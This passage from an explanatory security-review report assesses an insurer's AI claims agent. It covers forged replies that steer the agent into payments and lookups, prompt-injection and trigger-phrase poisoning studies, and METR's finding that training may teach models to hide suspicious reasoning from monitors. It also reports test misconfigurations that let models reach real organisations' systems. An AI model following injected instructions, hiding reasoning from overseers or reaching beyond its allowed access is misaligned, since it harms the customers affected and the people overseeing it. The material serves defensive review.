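It takes about 150 attempts to raise that chance to 95%. If the reviewer reports this injection and the tester doesn't find it in ten attempts, the reviewer is still right. Any comparison involving an agent should therefore state how many times the tester tried each attack.

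If the insurer has an old penetration test report, it can run a cheaper version by giving a new reviewer the documents as they stood before that test and withholding the results. The share of the tester's findings that the reviewer names would measure recall for the insurer's own kind of system and documents, which none of the published percentages can do.

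## Why do documents not reveal zero-day vulnerabilities, insider threats or a trained model's behaviour?

More training and time would probably have helped the student teams find more of the threats they overlooked, but wouldn't help a reviewer find a zero-day vulnerability, an employee's intention to steal or a trained model's reaction to a hostile letter, because the documents don't contain that information. A reviewer can still use the documents to work out how much damage each could do.

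### Identical documents, different systems

Two insurers can have the same diagram, dependency list and access matrix even if only one has an unknown bug in the code that opens attachments. As in the SQL injection example, a reviewer who reads only the documents has to reach the same conclusion about both insurers and will be wrong about one. A more skilled reviewer or a better language model would have the same problem.

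The argument is different for products the insurers buy. If both insurers run version 4.2 of the same firewall, they run the same code, so either both have a particular bug or neither does. The version number therefore determines whether the bug is present, but nobody can tell from the number until someone has found the bug in the product and published it. An insurer can then look up version 4.2 and learn that it needs an update.

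*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days of 2025, reports that attackers were exploiting at least one of two flaws in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package of business software, by 9 August, weeks before a patch was available. Google also found suspicious activity from 10 July. A customer who checked its dependency list that August would have seen the product's name and version, but nothing to connect them to the attacks.

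Some zero-days are design flaws, which a reader might find in the right documents. Charrier and colleagues say that attackers frequently exploit such flaws in business appliances, and that manufacturers have trouble detecting them because the software behaves as designed. But the insurer's documents show the firewall only as a labelled box, and the manufacturer holds the firewall's design documents. Attackers may want those design documents too. In a 2025 campaign that Google attributes to spies linked to China, intruders targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code and development documents. Charrier and colleagues warn that thieves could use such material to find new vulnerabilities.

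### How many zero-days there are and how long they last

Charrier and colleagues define a zero-day as a vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was public. They counted 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The true number is probably higher, because the count covers only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed. For example, most devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, can't run the software that would detect an intruder, so the 14 zero-days counted in these devices may be an underestimate.

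Operating systems accounted for 39 of the 90, and security and networking products for 21. An architect draws a firewall, for example, as protection for everything behind it, so a reviewer may examine only the components it protects and overlook that the firewall is itself software that an attacker can take over.

Measuring how long a zero-day stays secret is harder, because researchers need a collection of bugs that are still secret. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND obtained one for a 2017 study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. According to Federal Times, it contained more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, 40% of which were still not publicly known. The vulnerabilities had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, and developing a working attack took a median of 22 days. The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted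 a decade or longer. Neither severe bugs nor bugs in widely available programs disappeared sooner than others. So the insurer can't assume that someone would already have found any serious bug in a popular product.

Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that outsiders had discovered only about 5.7% of the bugs in the collection after a year. It also quotes Brown of the security company Exodus, who had seen bugs last closer to one year on average and three at most. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the collection was small and may not have been typical. The disagreement changes little for the insurer, because if an attack takes about three weeks to develop, a vulnerability that stays secret for one year leaves plenty of time to use it.

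These estimates also predate language models that can search software for bugs. In April 2026 Anthropic said that, by its own count, its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A month earlier, Charrier and colleagues had forecast that attackers would use AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities faster, and that defenders' agents would find some first and help to fix them. If both forecasts are right, zero-days should have shorter lives than they did in 2017, but attackers may discover more of them.

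An AI system that finds bugs this way needs the software itself. The insurer could run one on its own code, but that would go beyond a documents-only review. More discoveries also mean more published vulnerabilities, and Charrier and colleagues report that the time between publication and widespread attacks is shrinking. A reviewer should therefore check how quickly the insurer's procedures allow an urgent update. Documents can reveal weaknesses here, such as a rule that limits updates to one weekend a month.

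The insurer can also estimate its overall exposure without knowing where the next bug is. Suppose it relies on 30 outside products, and each has a 3% chance in a given year of containing a zero-day that somebody uses in attacks. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one product does is

1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.60

The 3% figure is invented, and an attack on a product somewhere in the world may never affect the insurer. Even so, a company that depends on many products should plan for one of them to fail this way.

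### Assuming that the gateway has fallen

In an assume-breach analysis, the reviewer assumes that an attacker has taken over a component and works out from the documents what the attacker could then reach. The reviewer doesn't need to know how the attacker got in, so the same analysis covers a zero-day, a stolen key and a malicious update.

1. Choose a component and suppose that the attacker controls it completely.
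2. List everything that the component receives, since the attacker can read all of it.
3. List everything that the component sends, and what each recipient does with it, since the attacker can change all of it.
4. List the logins and keys that the component holds.
5. Repeat the last three steps for any other component that the attacker can now direct.

The insurer's model gateway receives every request the agent makes to a language model. Each request contains the agent's standing instructions, the customer's letter and any claims records the agent has looked up. An attacker who controls the gateway can read all of this. The model's replies also pass through the gateway, so the attacker can read and change those too.

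The replies are more dangerous than the requests because the agent acts on the replies. A forged reply can make the agent order a payment or send an email under its own account. Neither provider's model has malfunctioned, so choosing a model that resists prompt injection wouldn't help.

The gateway has no connection to the claims database and no login for it, so the attacker can't query the database directly. But the attacker can forge a reply that instructs the agent to look up a neighbour's claim. The agent does so and puts the record into its next request, which passes through the gateway. The attacker can obtain any record that the agent's account can read, but only one lookup at a time and while the agent is running. A reviewer who stopped after noting the missing connection would underestimate the breach.

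The gateway also holds the keys for providers A and B. The attacker can use them to send requests at the insurer's expense, and may still be able to do so after the insurer repairs the gateway, unless the insurer replaces the keys. The attacker can also switch the gateway off, which stops the agent.

Redesigning the agent with a separate reader and a checked form reduces this damage only if ordinary programs enforce the design's rules. Suppose the agent has standing instructions to pay only the bank account on file. An attacker at the gateway writes the replies and can ignore those instructions. But if the payment service compares each order with the account on file, a forged reply can't send the money anywhere else. The table assumes that the lookup tool, the email service and the payment service each enforce the relevant rule, and that the payment service also limits the agent to €20,000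 a day.

| What an attacker at the gateway can do | Original agent | Redesigned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read data in requests | Letters and complete claims records | Letters and the fixed fields of records |
| Make the agent look up claims | Any claim that its account can read | Only claims of the customer who sent the letter |
| Make the agent send email | To any address | Only to the address on file |
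| Make the agent order payments | €500 each to any account, with no total | €500 each to the account on file, up to €20,000 a day |
| Query the claims database directly | No | No |
| Stop the agent | Yes | Yes |

Letters still appear in the right-hand column because the reader sends them to a model through the same gateway. If the agent handles 600 letters a day and the attacker adds one payment to each, the insurer loses €300,000 a day under the original design. Under the redesign, it loses at most €20,000, and the money goes to real customers, from whom the insurer may be able to recover it.

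The answer "no" for the database needs the most careful check, because it depends on a connection or key being absent. If an engineer left a database password on the gateway's machine while investigating a fault, the attacker will find it, as the malicious version of LiteLLM was built to do. The reviewer should ask for a list of every secret on that machine, not only those the gateway uses.

Assuming that an attacker takes over only one component at a time can also be too optimistic. The gateway, the agent and the payment service may all run on the same operating system, and a single zero-day in it could give an attacker control of all three. The reviewer should repeat the analysis for each group of components that share such a product. For this group, the payment service's checks no longer help, because the attacker controls the program that runs them. The insurer then has to rely on something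 outside the group, such as its bank's limit on outgoing payments.

If the reviewer assumes that every component is compromised at once, the attacker can do anything and the analysis gives no guidance. For most purposes, it is enough to consider the compromise of single components and of groups with an obvious shared weakness.

### What people could do and what they intend

An access matrix shows what each person could do. Two clerks with the same job have identical rows, even if one of them plans to pay a friend's false claim or has had their password stolen. A reviewer can tell from the matrix that any clerk, or anyone with a clerk's login, can order a payment of any size. To find out whether anyone is misusing that access, the insurer would need evidence about people's behaviour, such as a log showing that one clerk keeps paying the same bank account.

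The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how little a person's access rights reveal about their intentions. According to trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential information about Google's AI supercomputers to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. A Justice Department official said that he had abused his "privileged access", so an access matrix would probably have shown access that Google meant him to have.

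Prosecutors also said that Ding had an intern use his identification card several times while Ding was in China, to make it seem that he was working in his office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. A system recognises a card or password, but the company has to infer who is using it. Even the running system's records would have wrongly suggested that Ding was in his office.

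In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, but he let the theft convictions stand. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding was appealing in October, when the US State Department imposed sanctions on his business network. Prosecutors had eleven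 days of trial to establish what Ding intended, and the judge still found part of it unproven, so a reviewer with only a table of permissions has much less evidence from which to judge intent.

No court has yet ruled on the allegations in another case. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October and charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he was not authorised to take part in meetings in that room.

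Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, his lawyer pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only under a recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. In a filing of 23 November, prosecutors said they had found on his computer dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). He was then in custody, with a bail hearing set for the next day.

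If the allegations are true, an access matrix would have been correct but would not have helped, because the cell for Alfozan and the executives' meetings would have been empty. Access matrices describe rights over computers and data, and a reviewer would have no reason to expect one to include a television.

Employees can also cause harm without meaning to. Mint reports that OpenAI has presented its staff with a scenario in which a stranger at a playground, also there with a child, befriends an employee and asks about work. If the employee answers, information leaves the company without passing through any account or connection that a reviewer could trace.

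Documents are more useful for limiting what one person can take. A reviewer can ask whether an engineer's work computer can upload files to a personal cloud account, and whether anything limits or reports large transfers. Ding's uploads continued for almost a year. A diagram that includes staff computers and their outgoing connections would show such a route, but many architects draw only the servers.

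### What two-person approval achieves

Under two-person approval, such as the insurer's rule for code changes, an employee needs someone else's agreement to misuse an access right. It also protects against honest mistakes and a single stolen password. In fault-tree terms, the smallest set of people who can defeat the protection grows from one to two.

Two people who work together can do exactly what one could do before. How likely this is depends partly on who chooses the second person. Suppose the insurer has ten engineers and each has a 1% chance of being willing to take part in a theft. If the repository picks the approver at random, a dishonest engineer has a 1% chance of getting a willing one. If the engineer may choose any of the nine colleagues, the chance that at least one is willing is

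1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.086

or nearly 9%. The dishonest engineer still has to find that colleague, and asking the wrong person may lead to a report. The calculation also treats the engineers as independent, which is doubtful if they are friends or have the same grievance against the company. Random selection is a cheap improvement, and a reviewer can see in the documents whether the insurer uses it.

One person can sometimes supply both approvals. An engineer may have two accounts, or the identity provider's administrator may be able to reset a colleague's password and log in as that colleague. The reviewer should count people instead of accounts, and treat anyone who can take over another person's account as able to act for both. If the administrator can do this, the smallest set is still one person.

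The rule also fails when an honest approver doesn't read the change carefully. A malicious line is easy to miss among 3,000, especially when a colleague says the change is urgent. The documents may require approval, but they don't show how carefully approvers read. If someone outside the engineering team separately compares payments with claims, the insurer may catch what both engineers missed or agreed to hide.

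Two-person approval is practical for rare actions with serious consequences, such as copying a model's weights out of their usual location. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had already leaked beyond recovery by 2024. Two-person approval is poorly suited to everyday reading. Ding stole confidential pages, but Google's engineers could hardly have worked if they had needed a colleague's approval to read every such page. For reading, a company has to depend more on narrow access rights and on noticing when someone reads an unusual amount.

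### What the box labelled "model" leaves out

The insurer's diagram has a box for provider A's model and arrows for the text that goes in and out. It doesn't show how the model responds to a hostile letter that contains instructions for it. The box for provider B's model looks the same, even if A's model follows the instructions in one such letter in 1,000 and B's follows them in one in 20. If ten hostile letters arrive each month, A's model will follow the instructions in one about every eight years, and B's will do so every two months.

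This limit is stricter than the one for ordinary code. An engineer with a program's source code can read it and may find the bug. But a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no engineer wrote, and nobody can yet read them and list everything the model will do. So the insurer couldn't settle the question even if provider A sent it the weights.

*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a RAND report by Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), identifies 31 classes of vulnerability in the components of generative AI systems, from the training data to the interfaces people use. Most differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws because they come from the data, the model's structure or the goals of training rather than from a mistake in the code. Many can be only partly patched and can persist from one version of a model to the next.

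They judged that training data presents the greatest overall risk. An attacker can poison it by adding material that teaches the model a harmful behaviour. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models of quite different sizes produce gibberish when a prompt contained a chosen phrase. The models otherwise behaved normally. The experiment suggests that an attacker might need to control only a tiny part of a very large collection. However, the behaviour was harmless and the models were small by commercial standards, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone has done this to provider A.

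A worse case for the insurer would be a model that recommends payment whenever a letter contains a certain phrase. If provider A discloses that it trained the model on public web pages, the reviewer learns that strangers could have contributed to the data, but not whether any of them poisoned it. A list of sources can show that someone had the opportunity to tamper with the model, just as an access matrix can show that an employee had the opportunity to misuse a system.

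Testing the model would help with the first problem much more than with this one. A tester can send a few thousand hostile letters and count how many the model obeys. But to trigger a hidden behaviour, the tester has to guess the phrase. If the phrase is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹² possibilities, and a million tests a day would take more than 2,700 years. Researchers who can examine the model's internal workings may find the phrase faster, but the insurer rents the model and can't do this.

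Alhajjar and colleagues recommend assessing the risk of each component during design, which a reviewer can partly do from documents. The most exposed places include the text that the model receives with a request and the systems that retrieve records for it, and a good data-flow diagram shows both. Alhajjar and colleagues also recommend monitoring the model's behaviour and running tests that allow for the randomness of its answers, because a design review can't do either.

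### Should a design assume that the model will fail?

A reviewer who already assumes that a prompt injection will fool the model can also assume that poisoned training data or ordinary mistakes will make it misbehave. Because this analysis doesn't rely on the good behaviour of a particular version, it stays valid when provider A replaces the model, as long as the connections and permissions remain the same.

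The objection is that people use a language model because it usually gives good answers. If designers limit it to actions that would be harmless if an attacker took them, they may rule out the tasks that made it worth buying. For example, an agent that can't pay anyone is very safe, but the insurer's clerks would have to make all the payments.

Some protections interfere with the claims agent's work more than others. Checking that a payment goes to the account on file doesn't interfere, because the agent has no good reason to pay anyone else. Neither does limiting its lookups to the sender's claims. A daily payment limit, however, can delay genuine payments. Suppose the agent orders 80 genuine payments a day, averaging €200 each, for a total of €16,000. A limit of €20,000 would rarely delay any of them. Lowering it to €5,000 would reduce the worst daily loss by three-quarters, but it would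 also delay more than two-thirds of the money owed to customers. The insurer should first add the protections that don't interfere with the agent's work, and then decide whether the remaining risk justifies a lower limit.

The objection is strongest where the model's judgement is the whole task. Suppose the insurer wants the model to decide whether a customer's account of a burglary is believable. An ordinary program can check the date, the amount and the bank account, but not the judgement. If the insurer assumes the model is wrong, a person has to read every letter, and the model saves no time. The insurer can reasonably accept some risk by letting the model decide small claims, sending larger ones to a clerk and having staff check a random sample of the small ones. With a limit of €500 per claim, it can afford a few bad decisions. A hospital couldn't use the same reasoning to let a model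 choose drug doses, because a single error might kill someone.

The choice of model still matters when a design assumes failure. With good limits, the worst loss is the same whether the insurer uses provider A or B, but staff have far more to correct if the model fails every two months than if it fails every eight years. The reviewer can calculate the worst loss from the documents. To learn how often to expect failures, the insurer has to test both models on its own kind of letters and test again whenever the providers change the models.

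## How can a reviewer tell whether the documents match the running system?

A reviewer can correctly calculate the insurer's worst daily loss from its documents only if the payment service enforces the documented daily limit. Documentation drift is the growing difference between the documented system and the one engineers build and run. A reviewer can find some of this drift by comparing the documents with one another. Finding the rest requires evidence from outside them, such as an engineer's account of last week's work, an exported list of permissions or a log.

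### How documents become false

Most drift comes from ordinary work. Suppose provider B raises its prices and an engineer points the gateway at a third company instead. The agent still gets its answers, so nothing prompts anyone to redraw the diagram. Treude and Baltes (2026) explain in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* that code is less prone to this because compilers and automated tests check it continuously and catch errors quickly, while people update documents by hand, when they happen to think of it.

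Some parts of a system never enter its documents. *Recovering Software Architecture Intent from Historical Work Items using Generative AI* (2026), an industry case study, describes a project whose developers added cloud storage outside the formal design documentation. At the insurer, an engineer might give the agent a fourth tool that opens scanned letters in a document archive, and create an archive account for it. A reviewer with the old diagram would count three tools and wouldn't know the archive exists.

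Temporary permissions can outlast the work they were granted for. A contractor who moves old claims into a new database may need read access to all of them for a weekend. Somebody will grant that access promptly because the work can't start without it, but no work stops if nobody withdraws it on Monday. If the architect wrote the access matrix in January and the contractor came in March, the matrix never listed that access, so a reviewer has no reason to ask whether it is still in place.

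Authors may also leave things out because they want to pass the review. For example, a supplier asked whether a second person approves every code change might answer, "Our main repository enforces two-person approval." That can be true even if engineers on night duty change the live system with scripts they keep somewhere else. Such omissions are hard to detect because the person who wrote the answer often also chooses which documents to hand over. Asking for complete, dated lists helps. "The agent could call these tools and no others on 1 October" leaves much less room for omissions than "the agent's tools include the following".

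### Comparing a drawing with the code

Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, describe a way to find the differences between a drawing and a program:

1. An engineer draws boxes for the parts of the program and arrows for the connections that they expect.
2. A tool extracts the actual connections from the code, for example which function calls which.
3. The engineer writes a map that assigns the files in the code to boxes in the drawing.
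4. The tool compares the two sets of arrows.

If *H* is the set of arrows in the drawing and *M* is the set that the tool gets from the code, the comparison has three possible results:

- convergences, which are in both: *H* ∩ *M*
- divergences, which are only in the code: *M* \ *H*
- absences, which are only in the drawing: *H* \ *M*

One of their examples was NetBSD, a version of the Unix operating system with about 250,000 lines of code. A developer who knew other versions of Unix drew how he expected its memory management to work. The tool compared his drawing with more than 15,000 calls in the code and took twenty seconds to show the result. The part that handles files called the part that moves data between memory and disk, which he hadn't drawn. He had drawn calls in the opposite direction, but the code had none. He concluded that the calls he hadn't drawn came from a deliberate optimisation,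 so a divergence isn't necessarily a mistake.

Applied to the insurer, part of the comparison might look like this.

| Connection | In the diagram | In the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to model gateway | Yes | Yes | Convergence |
| Agent to claims database | Yes | Yes | Convergence |
| Gateway to provider A | Yes | Yes | Convergence |
| Gateway to provider B | Yes | No | Absence |
| Agent to document archive | No | Yes | Divergence |

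The absence leaves the insurer without a backup, so provider A is a single point of failure. The divergence means the agent reads scanned letters from a store nobody has examined, and those letters may contain a prompt injection. In a security review, absences tend to undermine protections the owner was counting on, and divergences to add routes for an attacker.

The comparison is only as accurate as what the tool extracts. If the insurer keeps the gateway's routing in a configuration file, an engineer can switch off provider B and leave the code for calling it in place. The table would then show a convergence for a connection that no longer works.

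*Checking security compliance between models and code* (Tuma, Peldszus and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to security. The researchers annotated data-flow diagrams with the protections that each process should provide, such as encryption, and checked whether Java programs provided them. Software proposed which code matched each part of the diagram, and a person accepted or corrected the proposals. The two types of check had an average precision of 79.6% and 100%, and an average recall of 65.5% and 94.5%. On average, at most about a fifth of the problems reported by either type were false alarms, but one type missed about a third of what it should have found.

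An insurer with an ordinary drawing can't simply run such a tool. According to *Can I Check What I Designed?* (2026), existing methods accept only particular design notations and perform only particular checks. They also need the code, which a supplier may refuse to hand over. The insurer could ask the supplier to run the comparison and share the result.

Software can also write a new description from the code. *CIAO* (2026) tests a program that does this in about three minutes, at an average cost of $1.19. One participant wanted it for an internal penetration-testing tool whose code had changed faster than its documents. A generated description is useful for finding the forgotten archive, but it records whatever the engineers built. The insurer should keep the old diagram, because somebody still has to compare the new description with a statement of what the engineers were supposed to build.

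### How often are documents wrong?

Murphy and colleagues write that engineers' drawings are "almost always inaccurate", but they support this with only a handful of cases. In one, a NetBSD developer drew the structure he expected from experience, so his errors don't show how far any documentation had drifted from the code. In another, a 6,000-line subsystem matched its design documents completely.

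Much better figures come from "context files", a new kind of document that programmers write to tell coding agents how a project is organised. Many of these files contain a short architecture description. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked such files from 3,346 open-source projects against the code. They looked at 41,090 statements about where a file or folder is, and 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries.

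Ghimire and Damian estimate that 2.2% of the statements about location were wrong. They also followed 44,732 statements that were correct when written, and 2.6% became outdated over a median of 1.7 months. Developers corrected or removed 61% of the outdated ones, usually in the same change that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended, so errors not fixed within the first day or two tend to remain.

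The rules were much less reliable. At least 33 of the 184 (18%) were already false when they were written, mostly because older code broke them, and nearly all stayed false. One project's file prohibited agents from using an interface library that the code then used in 132 places. It included a note that the team was removing the library, but most files had no such note. The true share of false rules is probably higher, because when Ghimire and Damian checked 40 rules that had seemed intact, they found violations of five.

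This matters to a security reviewer because many statements about security are rules. "Only the gateway may call a model provider" is a rule, and so is "the pipeline cannot delete the audit log". Suppose the insurer's documents contain five such rules, each with an 18% chance of being false. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is false is

1 − 0.82⁵ ≈ 0.63

The calculation is rough, since errors probably cluster in neglected documents. The 18% also comes from rules that programmers mostly wrote as advice. If the identity provider enforces a rule, though, old code can't break it unnoticed. The reviewer should therefore ask which program enforces each rule, and expect trouble where a rule relies only on people knowing it.

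Many projects can contain an outdated reference even when few references are outdated. Treude and Baltes ran an older checking tool on context files from 356 projects. Only 1.27% of the references they could verify were out of date, but 23.0% of the projects had at least one. They inspected 50 of the flagged cases by hand and judged 32 to be genuinely outdated, so they present the 23.0% as a sign that the method works rather than as a precise figure.

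None of these studies measured security documents inside companies. A private company has fewer outsiders who might report a mistake, but it may have auditors who insist on updates. Ghimire and Damian also cite an industrial study in which teams had fixed fewer than half of the detected violations after four months, and architects often changed the model instead of the code. A diagram may therefore match the code because someone removed a protection from the diagram rather than adding it to the code.

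### Checks that need no attack

The insurer's reviewer can check the documents in several ways without trying to break into the system. These are listed here from the weakest evidence about the running system to the strongest. NIST would class most of them as examination or interviewing, and the last as a test.

**Cross-reading** means comparing documents that different people wrote. The architecture document might state that the agent has exactly three tools, while the access matrix gives the agent's account the right to read a document archive. At least one of them is wrong. Cross-reading is good at refuting a claim like this but poor at confirming it, since two documents may agree only because one author copied from the other.

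**Interviews.** The insurer's procedures state that a second person approves every code change. An engineer who is asked whether this is true will probably say yes. A better question is how the last urgent repair reached the live system, and who was awake at the time. Asking two engineers separately, before they have seen the official answer, works best. People forget things and protect their colleagues, so a reassuring interview proves little. But an interview may be the quickest way to hear about something no document mentions, such as the contractor who came in March.

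**Exported settings and permissions.** Suppose the documents state that the build pipeline can no longer delete the audit log. An administrator can export the current permissions from the service that stores the log, which will show whether the statement is true at that moment. The reviewer should ask for the original file or watch the administrator produce it, because anyone can edit a spreadsheet. The file has to include rights that an account gets through group membership, since those are easy to miss. It won't show a right that somebody granted and then withdrew before the export. Exported settings can also differ from those in use. Some programs read their configuration only when they start, so a file that an engineer corrected last week may have no effect until somebody restarts the program.

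According to the documents, the payment service refuses the agent's orders once they reach €20,000 in a day, and a reviewer can check this claim against the logs. A single day with €23,000 of completed payments would disprove it. A year without such a day wouldn't confirm it, because the agent normally orders about €16,000 a day and may never have reached the limit. To confirm the claim, the reviewer needs a day when the agent's orders exceeded €20,000, perhaps after a storm, and a record that the service refused the excess.

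Logs are useful only if somebody reads them with the right question in mind. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that some of the company's security tests had been misconfigured and that its models had reached the systems of three real organisations. The written instructions for the tests described a restriction that the setup didn't have, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing the records of 141,006 test runs. It identified all three by the day after the review began, although evidence of the earliest had been in the records for about three months, since April.

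**Planned failover drills.** The insurer claims that the agent will keep working if provider A fails. To check, staff announce a time, block the gateway's connection to A and watch whether letters still get processed. The drill is the only one of these checks that causes a failure instead of waiting for one, so it can reveal a switch that fails or an expired key for provider B. It carries some risk, so the staff should agree beforehand when to stop. A successful drill on a quiet Sunday doesn't show that the agent would keep working on a Monday morning, when provider B's limit on requests may be too low.

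The reviewer doesn't have to run every check on every statement. It makes sense to start with the statements that support the most important findings. For the insurer, these cover the daily limit, the rule that payments go only to the account on file, and the backup provider.

### What a SOC 2 report adds

The insurer can't export provider A's permissions or read its logs. Instead, it will probably receive a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the standard for these reports. The company writes a description of its own system, and an independent accountant examines that description and the controls in it before giving an opinion.

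A Type I report gives the accountant's opinion, as of a single date, on whether the system description is fair and the controls are suitably designed. A Type II report covers a period, often three to twelve months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively during that time.

Suppose provider A promises to close the accounts of departing employees within one day. For a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the procedure would work if people followed it. For a Type II report, the accountant also picks some employees who left during the year and compares their last day with the day their accounts closed. The Type II report is much better evidence, but a sample can miss late closures. If provider A was late in 5% of cases, a sample of 25 would contain no late case about 28% of the time (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28).

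The report's scope matters as much as its type. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the company chooses whether to include availability, so a favorable report may not cover outages at all. The company may also leave out its suppliers' controls. Provider A's report could then exclude site X, the shared site whose failure would take down both of the insurer's providers. Most reports also list things that customers have to do themselves, such as protecting their keys. If the insurer doesn't do them, the accountant's opinion doesn't apply to its situation.

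### Documentation duties under the EU AI Act

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires whoever develops a high-risk AI system, or sells it under their own name, to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep the documentation up to date. Annex IV of the Act lists the required contents, which include the system's architecture, where the training data came from, arrangements for human oversight, cybersecurity measures, and dated and signed test reports.

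These duties haven't started yet. Many were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. *The National Law Review* reported that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed sensitive uses, such as assessing people's credit or pricing life and health insurance. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. Handling claims isn't a listed use, so the insurer's agent probably falls outside these rules.

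Companies that develop general-purpose models, like providers A and B, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. They must document how they trained and tested a model, and tell companies that build it into their own AI systems about its abilities and limits. The insurer can ask for this information now.

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, Article 43 lets the company assess its own system before it goes on the market, although Fortune (2026) reported that high-risk systems need an external assessment. The company compares its documentation with the Act's requirements and checks that its design process matches what it wrote. A regulator may ask for the file later, but until then the company is judging its own documents.

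### Reviews that rely on the developer's answers

Outside reviewers of AI developers face the same problem as the insurer, on a larger scale. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on, and Anthropic answered in writing.

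One assumption concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing it down, which would make reading the reasoning a poor way to catch bad behaviour. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. METR asked for details, so Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Parts of the risk report changed as a result.

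METR also wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. When it published, it had interviewed one and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It couldn't directly verify some of Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because of its experience with earlier models and its own measurements of what Claude could do.

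In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted copy. Another review followed in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development, and had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". Unusually for a reviewer, METR also stated what it would have concluded from the report alone. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

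*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors rely more on information from the company at the lower levels, while at level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper describes level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommends level 2, which involves more access to private information, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, so no audit of a leading AI developer can currently rule out such deception.

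### Do audits of documents create false confidence?

Critics of document-based audits worry that few customers read past the conclusion, and that customers can't tell from the phrase "independently audited" whether the auditor tested the controls or only read a description of them. Brundage and colleagues warn that the conclusion may also become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. The auditor also has a conflict of interest, because the company under audit usually pays for the audit.

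An audit can even leave the insurer less safe than before. Suppose its managers read provider A's SOC 2 report and decide they no longer need a daily payment limit. The report may be entirely accurate, but it doesn't cover how A's model responds to a hostile letter.

Defenders reply that a written claim gives other people something to hold the company to. A customer can put it in a contract and sue if it was false. Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, a company can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request. Employees can also object, and METR asked Anthropic to let its own staff see the checklist answers so they could point out errors. The corrected answer about training pressure modestly supports this view, since the error came to light because METR had asked for a specific written claim and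 then followed up on it.

The reply is convincing where the danger is a company that would lie if there were no penalty. It is weaker against drift, because a penalty can't deter a mistake that nobody has noticed, although it may persuade companies to check more often. In the July 2026 incidents, neither company knew that the written description was wrong. Compensation also arrives too late for customers whose medical details have leaked. The insurer should therefore collect written claims from its suppliers but keep its own payment limit whatever they promise.

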